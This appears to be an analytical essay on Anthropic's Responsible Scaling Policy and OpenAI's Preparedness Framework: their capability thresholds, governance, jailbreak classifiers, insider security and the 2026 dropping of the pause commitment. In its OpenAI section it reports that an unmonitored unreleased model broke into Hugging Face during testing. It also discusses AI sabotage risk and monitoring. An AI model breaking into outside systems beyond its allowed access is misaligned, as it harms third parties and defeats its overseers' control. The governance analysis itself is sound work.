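| Ordinary year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Efficiency research at twice its usual pace | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Efficiency research at three times its usual pace | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Without extra computing power, efficiency research would have to go three times as fast as usual to reach 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the pace of that research, because their experiments may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic says more generally that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

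These figures are only an illustration. Anthropic did not state the actual baseline in version 3.1 or later, so readers of the current policy cannot use its formula to work out what number to watch for. On the older estimate of 35-fold growth a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of more than 1,000-fold a year.

Version 3.1 also required that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic added a second way to reach the threshold, for models that could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost. This is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher.

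Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the comparison again in July. Under version 3.1, the company compared actual progress with the progress it would expect without much help from AI. Suppose research is getting harder, and effective compute would grow only 3-fold a year without AI tools but keeps growing 9-fold with them. By that comparison, AI has doubled the rate of progress, even though the overall trend has not changed. Version 3.4 excludes this case by also requiring progress to be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. In the example, that would again require 81-fold growth.

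Anthropic argued that if AI is only making up for a slowdown, the trend may well continue without speeding up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasoning is sound as long as the slowdown lasts. If AI is sustaining a rate of progress that would otherwise have halved, and the cause of the slowdown then goes away, progress could speed up very suddenly. The revised threshold would give no warning of this unless Anthropic's forecasts anticipated it.

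### Applying the AI research threshold

At first, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds in version 2.1 by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, since such a model could hardly replace a researcher. This stopped working once models could do those tasks. By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

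Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, so that safety would not depend on those assessments alone.

A staff survey is a defensible way to apply a threshold about researchers at Anthropic, since the staff know the job. But 16 people is a very small sample, and they may have felt pressure because they were judging their employer's product. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

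The clause about causes became relevant with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, five days after version 3.1 took effect. The model scored far above the trend on an index that combines many capability tests. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier rate, so most of the range lay above a doubling. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic did not share the details, so outsiders could see the jump in the scores but could not tell whether it counted towards the threshold.

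By August, Anthropic also had an internal system, Model 2, that it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one test, the model had to find the causes of problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work and that staff had since solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic took 85% as the level at which a model could replace its research staff. On the broader capability index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

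The same model looks quite different on the two measures. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for specialised internal work, which would explain the gap. The 85% mark is a judgement, because finding the cause of a known problem is only part of what researchers do.

The same Risk Report explains how Anthropic understands the threshold. The company most fears a rise in effective compute of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. It regards a doubling of the rate of progress as a possible early warning of such a rise, not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

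METR then examined the August report with access to a private version and much other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Better access to evidence would therefore help outsiders, but would not by itself produce agreement.

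On 10 November, five days after METR published these reviews, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company attributes this to "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than to what it had observed in current models. Anthropic had written a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

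As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. One is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy covers progress that the company observes "or expect[s]", so a company can meet its own threshold before it has built a model that does. Version 2.1 had similar wording, covering progress the company "observed or projected".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. The policy does not specify what happens when the company has met the threshold based on a forecast but no existing model has crossed it.

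### The zone of ambiguity in biology

The problem with the biological threshold was more the evidence than the wording. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because quick tests could not establish whether the risk was high or low, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0.

The quick tests are useful mainly when a model fails them, because a model that lacks basic knowledge of a subject is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. A model that passes may still be of little use to someone who cannot grow a cell culture or notice that a procedure has gone wrong, so testers then need evidence of what people can do with the model's help.

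A wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work, comes closer to the comparison in Anthropic's policy. The company supported one such trial, which it called extensive, but reported in February 2026 only that the results "remain ambiguous". The announcement included no figures or description of the design, so readers cannot tell from it whether the effect was small, there were too few participants, or the tasks were too unlike the real danger.

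Anthropic attributed the ambiguity especially to how long such studies take, since more powerful models are available by the time they end. If a trial showed that an old model helped beginners a great deal, its stronger successors probably would too, but a finding of no effect would apply only to the old model. Slow trials can therefore confirm a danger but can rarely rule one out for the models in use, which a company would need to do to relax its safeguards. OpenAI had a similar problem when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking.

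Anthropic has also tried to make its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons easier to assess. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can replace the scarce experts that such a project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic now gives examples of a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and of scarce expertise, such as a field with perhaps hundreds of suitable specialists worldwide. It also lowered the scale of harm from events far worse than COVID-19 to events comparable to it or worse.

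Testers can now ask more specifically whether a model could do what one of those specialists would do for the team. But thezvi worries that Anthropic will look only at this route to a weapon. Star's account of standardisation predicts that dangers that do not fit the category may go unexamined. A model might, for example, help a team find a method that needs no rare specialist.

### Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

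The main defence of flexible wording is that fixed tests go out of date, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Software tasks lasting a few hours and quick tests of biological knowledge once separated ordinary models from worrying ones, but they no longer do. A policy that permanently tied its safeguards to such tests would soon treat every new model alike. It could also miss dangers nobody had thought of when the company wrote it.

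Thezvi accepts that companies sometimes need to be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks they should honour a threshold even when crossing it looks harmless, since people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the crossing should not count. He expects companies to change a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed, and to act cautiously with an obviously risky model that technically stays below one. He wants it to be much harder to change rules while a decision is pending.

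The timing of Anthropic's revisions shows why this matters. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which the August Risk Report assessed the company's models, and version 3.1 preceded Mythos Preview by less than a week. This timing does not prove a motive. Anthropic published its reasons each time, and in November, despite the stricter July test, it announced that it had met the threshold. Still, outsiders have little means of telling whether a revision was an honest correction or a convenient change.

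The stronger objection is that only Anthropic can give an authoritative answer. Under version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff were to follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive on unintended ambiguities, and the company would aim to clarify the text in its next update. In version 3.4, the officer is still responsible for interpreting the policy. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the fundamental principle of the third version, which leaves readers to trust the company's judgement.

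Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, are more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they welcome the added transparency of the Risk Reports but note that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

METR's reviews partly answer the objection, since an outside organisation saw confidential evidence and publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore knows that METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, but cannot fully assess why. The decision also remained with Anthropic, so the arrangement only partly passes the test of settlement.

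Anthropic has since proposed to publish more figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research is done by AI, and plans to place independent evaluators inside the company. The measure would help outsiders judge whether automation could explain a speed-up, but it would not show whether the threshold had been reached. AI could do most of the research while overall progress stayed constant, the case Anthropic excluded in July.

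Anthropic also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under version 2.1, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, it considers the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. Uncertainty, which used to count in favour of stronger safeguards, can now leave the threshold unmet until the company decides otherwise. Anthropic may still choose to be cautious, as it was in biology. The need for flexible tests does not explain this change, because under version 2.1 staff could already replace outdated tests even though the rule for doubtful cases was fixed.

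## How companies use the frameworks internally

When a company treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold, it has to put the promised safeguards in place, which no single team can do. For example, ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, combined a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse of a model, with a security standard, meant to prevent theft of its weights. Many departments could share the goal of the deployment standard, but staff had two different ideas of what they were trying to achieve with the security standard.

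Most of the public evidence about how companies use the frameworks internally comes from Karnofsky. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He saw the work closely, but his account also defends the version of the policy he led, and it has the same "managerial bias" as Star and Griesemer's history of the museum. The engineers and customer staff who did much of the work appear only as Karnofsky, who advised them, describes them.

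### The work behind ASL-3

The deployment standard was mainly a defence against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give help its safeguards should block. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan with four layers of protection. Access controls would let the company apply different restrictions to some users, such as approved safety testers. One set of classifiers would check conversations in real time, and another would examine them afterwards, perhaps with a cheap model flagging suspicious material for a stronger one to analyse. If a jailbreak still got through, staff would patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

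Researchers could develop a classifier largely by themselves, but Karnofsky lists a good deal of other work. Engineers had to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep it fast and cheap, and change those systems whenever the classifier changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked and decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure partners offering its models on their own platforms used the same classifiers and rules.

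The people responsible for these tasks had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. In Karnofsky's account, the policy helped by making protection against jailbreaks a declared company-wide goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect the goal and met regularly with people from many departments. An engineer who thought the biological danger was exaggerated could still see that the company had made a public commitment and that senior managers expected the work to get done.

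Karnofsky says researchers at Anthropic prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main defence against jailbreaks, largely because of the policy. He believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. He thinks some teams would have treated jailbreaks as important and others would not, and protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

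The adviser's account is reasonable evidence that the policy passes the test of joint work inside Anthropic. He is specific about the mechanism, and the work had commercial costs, since classifiers use computing power and sometimes annoy paying customers. Records from the time would make the evidence stronger. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its policy, but a comparison with a similar company that had no framework would be more convincing than one adviser's opinion.

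Karnofsky is much less sure that the result was worth the effort. The classifiers protect against amateurs making chemical and biological weapons, which he does not consider one of the most extreme dangers from AI. He values the work partly as practice for defending against worse forms of misuse later.

Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. The staff who wrote it had to collect information from many teams, which helped them see where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky likes this arrangement because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid them.

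This is close to what Star meant by movement between loose and precise use. Staff turned a general promise into particular settings and exemptions, then had to justify those choices in terms of the promise. Having to write the next report kept the engineers' version connected to the public version.

### Two ideas of ASL-3 security

Anthropic's staff had more trouble with the security standard. Some believed that the company was trying to protect its weights even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to them. Others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the first aim unrealistic in the time available. By February 2026 he thought the company probably met the second even without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. (Model weights are very large files, so a limit of this kind makes them slow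 to steal.)

The ambitious interpretation had some support in the policy. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government, willingly or under pressure. That exclusion did not obviously cover a skilled employee who wanted to sell the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included measures against insiders. Employees would have different levels of clearance and would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights, and outside experts would simulate insider attacks. However, these measures also fit the modest interpretation, because they can stop a careless or moderately skilled employee without stopping an expert.

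An earlier revision probably made the disagreement more likely. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the result it wanted, so that staff could adapt as risks and available protections changed. To check a result, staff must agree on which attackers the protections have to stop, whereas they can check a list of controls without agreeing on its purpose. Anthropic said the same revision clarified which attackers those were, but Karnofsky's account suggests that the confusion persisted.

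Anthropic settled the matter in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, from the threats its security standard covers. It described the revision as minor. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a separate reason for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3 security. In biology, the company feared that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of requests, than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. In automated AI research, it was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not require anyone to steal the weights.

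The argument about AI research is fairly convincing, but the one about biology is weaker. A single employee who stole a model and posted it online could give a great many people an unguarded copy, so the harm from one theft depends little on how many people could steal the model. The comparison with jailbreaks also depends on how good the classifiers are, because better classifiers make jailbreaking harder and theft a relatively more attractive way to get an unguarded model.

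The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and said it met that standard. thezvi's general objection to changing rules while a decision is pending applies here. In Anthropic's defence, a company that finds its staff working towards two different standards should tell them which one it means, and Anthropic published the change with its reasons. But it chose the easier standard when it needed to meet one, and its stated reasons concern only the danger from insiders. Karnofsky's account indicates that the harder standard was also out of reach, and readers of the change log can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

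The stricter idea still appears elsewhere in the policy, as a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It now recommends that any developer whose models cross the threshold for automated AI research protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and gives its own chief executive's position as an example. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive records of important AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so what it owes the public on insiders is now a practical question.

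Karnofsky thinks pursuing ASL-3 security did some good because it led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capabilities faster. He is less certain about the company's focus on model weights, because work on a few prominent measures may have taken attention from many small improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. In his view, the deployment goal worked better because it was both ambitious and achievable, while "ASL-3 security" was only one or the other, depending on how it was interpreted.

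### Who may interpret and who may decide

Disagreements like the one about insiders make it important who has the authority to say what a framework means. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, senior managers hold most of that authority:

| Matter | Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | OpenAI (April 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model |
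| Assessing the risks | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation |
| Making the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Oversight by the board | The board receives approved Risk Reports, and must approve some of them | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
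| Changing the framework | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership decides |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually wide role. The same person interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits this power by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. The company also updates the board every quarter on reported violations.

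Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust and the board normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Both must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds given the risks other companies' models already pose. This exception makes sense because a company under competitive pressure can easily persuade itself that its model adds little risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the trust's approval to select the reviewers. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy.

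OpenAI relies more on a committee. Its Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders from different departments, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes the final decision if the group needs one. The group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. When it reviews a model's safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

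The group therefore interprets "sufficiently minimized", but it can be overruled. Even if an engineer has measured a safeguard against an exact pass mark and the group has judged it insufficient, the chief executive can still approve the launch unless the board intervenes.

Employees can partly check these decisions. At OpenAI they can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with most of the rest. Before July 2026 it had promised the complete version to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it decided that some material was too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. In February 2026 it also introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the policy, so that they can raise a question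 of interpretation without accusing anyone.

Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. They could establish, for instance, that the right people approved a Risk Report on time. They will not judge whether Anthropic's decisions were right, and their review could not establish that the people who approved the report understood the danger.

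Formal roles can also reveal little about who does the daily work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework how many people prepare the evidence or where in the company they work.

Staff at both companies also have to keep their voluntary frameworks separate from their legal duties. OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, but the company says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's policy uses the term in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. A safety researcher and a company lawyer could therefore give different answers about whether a risk is catastrophic, and both be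 correct.

### Pressure on the people who assess risk

Karnofsky is less favourable to the old policy when he discusses ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had not described it in detail, but he says people generally understood that it would require protection against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection that quickly without stopping AI development or slowing it drastically.

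Staff no longer felt the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. They could attempt long-shot projects that would probably waste resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The goal was too distant and abstract for any department to know what to do next.

It also affected how people assessed models. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy could force a very costly slowdown that Karnofsky thought would bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure himself, but does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

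His statement about the pressure deserves more weight than his reassurance that the decisions were reasonable, because he took part in the process he is judging. Employees rarely volunteer that their company had a strong incentive to underestimate danger, although the admission also helped his argument for changing the policy. METR agreed with the conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, which offers some independent support, but it also found the evidence inadequate, and pressure can influence a judgment most when the evidence is weak. Even honest assessors may ask for another test when a result is alarming and accept the first one when it is not.

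Anthropic responded in version 3.0 by removing most of the automatic consequences, including the commitment to pause. A Risk Report now has to describe the risk, but it does not have to show that the company has met a fixed standard. Anthropic moved its goals for safeguards into the separate roadmap. When Karnofsky and his colleagues drafted the roadmap, they asked who would have to help with each goal and whether those people thought it was feasible. Karnofsky compares the approach to running, where he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record.

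People inside Anthropic have debated whether the roadmap will motivate staff as strongly as the old commitments did. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic. He thinks the old policy motivated staff mainly through a publicly declared goal that leadership supported, and that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives. The success of the ASL-3 classifiers doesn't show whether he is right, because staff then had both a public goal and a policy that tied models to safeguards, and either could have been the reason for the success.

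The early results do not settle it either. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after adopting the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its roadmap goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can complete tasks like these by assigning people to them. A harder test will come when a roadmap goal conflicts with the launch of a valuable model.

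Pressure to find models harmless does not always determine the outcome. In August 2026, OpenAI staff could not rule out that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold, even though OpenAI had kept strict consequences for crossing it. OpenAI announced this the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, for its most capable training runs.

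But OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach makes it hard to tell how much of the later caution came from the framework. It also shows that a company can underestimate a model without any evidence of commercial pressure, and that safeguards that depend on the estimate will then be missing when staff need them.

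OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the text that August. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that staff produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company published initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to formalise the practices. Under such a rule, researchers would have to justify continuing a training run long before anyone prepared a launch.

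## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Some people thought Anthropic had broken a promise, others thought it had revised a plan that it had always said it would revise, and both groups could quote Anthropic in support.

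### A clear rule in a document open to change

Anthropic explained in 2023 how a pause would work. If a model in training triggered a warning test and the safeguards for the next safety level were not ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, they would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, they would lock down its weights immediately, and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

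Anthropic's other statements encouraged readers to take this as a firm promise. When it announced the policy, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of it. Anyone who took "unilaterally" seriously would have expected Anthropic to pause whatever its competitors did. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay addressed to people who wanted a temporary stop to AI development, presents such policies as a concrete way to achieve one, since a company could build more capable models only if tests showed that this was appropriate.

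Other readers saw the policy as a plan that would change. In the same announcement, Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess" and predicted that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests. A reader would hardly have guessed from this that the company might remove the pause.

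The rule about when to pause was therefore fairly clear. But readers could not tell how firmly Anthropic would hold to the rule, because the 2023 policy contained a procedure for changing it and did not limit the changes.

### Three escape clauses

The promise was hardest to interpret in the case where Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not. METR, then called ARC Evals, addressed this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic published its policy. METR listed readiness to pause among the five components of a good policy, and thought that some extreme capabilities might call for an indefinite pause. But it feared that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue in some circumstances, provided it openly admitted the danger.

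Anthropic had a much narrower exception in 2023 and broadened it in October 2024. The three clauses differ both in when a company could relax its limits and in what it had to do in return:

| Clause | When the company could relax its limits | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
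| METR, September 2023 | When other developers posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | When another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |

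Anthropic's later clause was easier to use than METR's because the company did not have to try every alternative first. The clause relied on marginal risk, the idea that Anthropic would add little danger by continuing if a competitor was already creating it. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning when it set its safety levels in 2023. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, explaining that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

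From October 2024, the promise to pause depended partly on what competitors did. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic put this condition in a footnote on page 13, where few casual readers would have noticed it. The first sentence of the summary still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. In version 2.2, Anthropic also committed to pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The company announced that same month that it met the ASL-3 standard, so the rule was unlikely to stop any training.

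### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic calls the second list its recommendations for the industry and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For four kinds of dangerous capability, it sets the two lists side by side:

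| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to show | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Helping better-resourced groups make new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | The same for well-staffed and well-funded attackers | Anthropic makes no forecast |
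| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems, how staff monitor them and the level of risk | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automated AI research | Pursue its published safety goals and issue externally reviewed Risk Reports | Neither states nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | Anthropic expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk |

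On automated AI research, Anthropic's plan for itself differs most from its recommendation to the industry. The company promises to work on safety, but it asks the industry to show that the models are safe.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts with a lower level and will add stronger protection if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also points out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, so the change affects only how it will handle more dangerous future models.

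Anthropic replaced the old requirements with goals set out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). One goal is to find weaknesses in its models more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme. Another is to publish a "regulatory ladder" of proposed laws that become stricter as the risks increase. Anthropic can change these goals, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it cannot achieve it. It does not have to stop training or delay a launch if it misses a goal.

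Risk Reports, due every three to six months, preserve part of METR's idea that a company which continues despite the danger should say so. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it has committed to saying when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. If it argues that its contribution is small while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The reports also cover internal models that pose significant additional risk, which GovAI considers a real advance because a model can be dangerous before its release.

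Anthropic must get outside review of these reports only when they cover a highly capable model and are so heavily redacted that readers could not properly judge the company's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential information. Karnofsky says the threshold is high because the practice is new and the company could hardly defend itself in public against an unfair review based on secret evidence, though he thinks the threshold should ideally be lower. GovAI objects that until a report meets both conditions, Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

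### Three arguments for dropping the pause

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

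The danger is real, but the October 2024 footnote already made an exception for it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception if a reckless competitor drew level, so competition alone does not justify removing the pause. GovAI's further reason for removing it is that the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Karnofsky gives two more. He thinks that using the exception would have alarmed nobody and only taught other companies that they could drop inconvenient commitments. He also thinks staff could not have worked towards the old requirements and the new roadmap at the same time.

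Karnofsky's point about the two plans is the most convincing of these. The temptation GovAI describes remains, because Anthropic can still cite marginal risk to justify continuing. The main check is that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report. The argument from competition also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. That may be true, but Anthropic is poorly placed to judge it, and any competitor could make the same claim about itself.

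Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the race to build powerful AI differently. In the policy, Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, in which all the developers might accept restraint if they could rely on each other. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to pause was even less likely to produce a wider agreement than Anthropic's explanation implies.

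The second argument is that capability tests gave unclear evidence. Anthropic says that because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for others to act, particularly when US politics favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. Karnofsky now thinks that he and METR were wrong to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to convince everyone. He says that a company that paused in the long interval between those two points would seem to be raising a false alarm.

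This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would work as an alarm. But a pause was also supposed to stop Anthropic itself from building a model it could not control or protect, and for that purpose unclear evidence is a reason for more caution. Anthropic accepted this when it activated ASL-3 without proof that its models were dangerous, though the safeguards it needed then were practical and those for the next level might not have been.

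The third argument is that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Level 5 is intended to stop the most capable state attackers in their highest-priority operations. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

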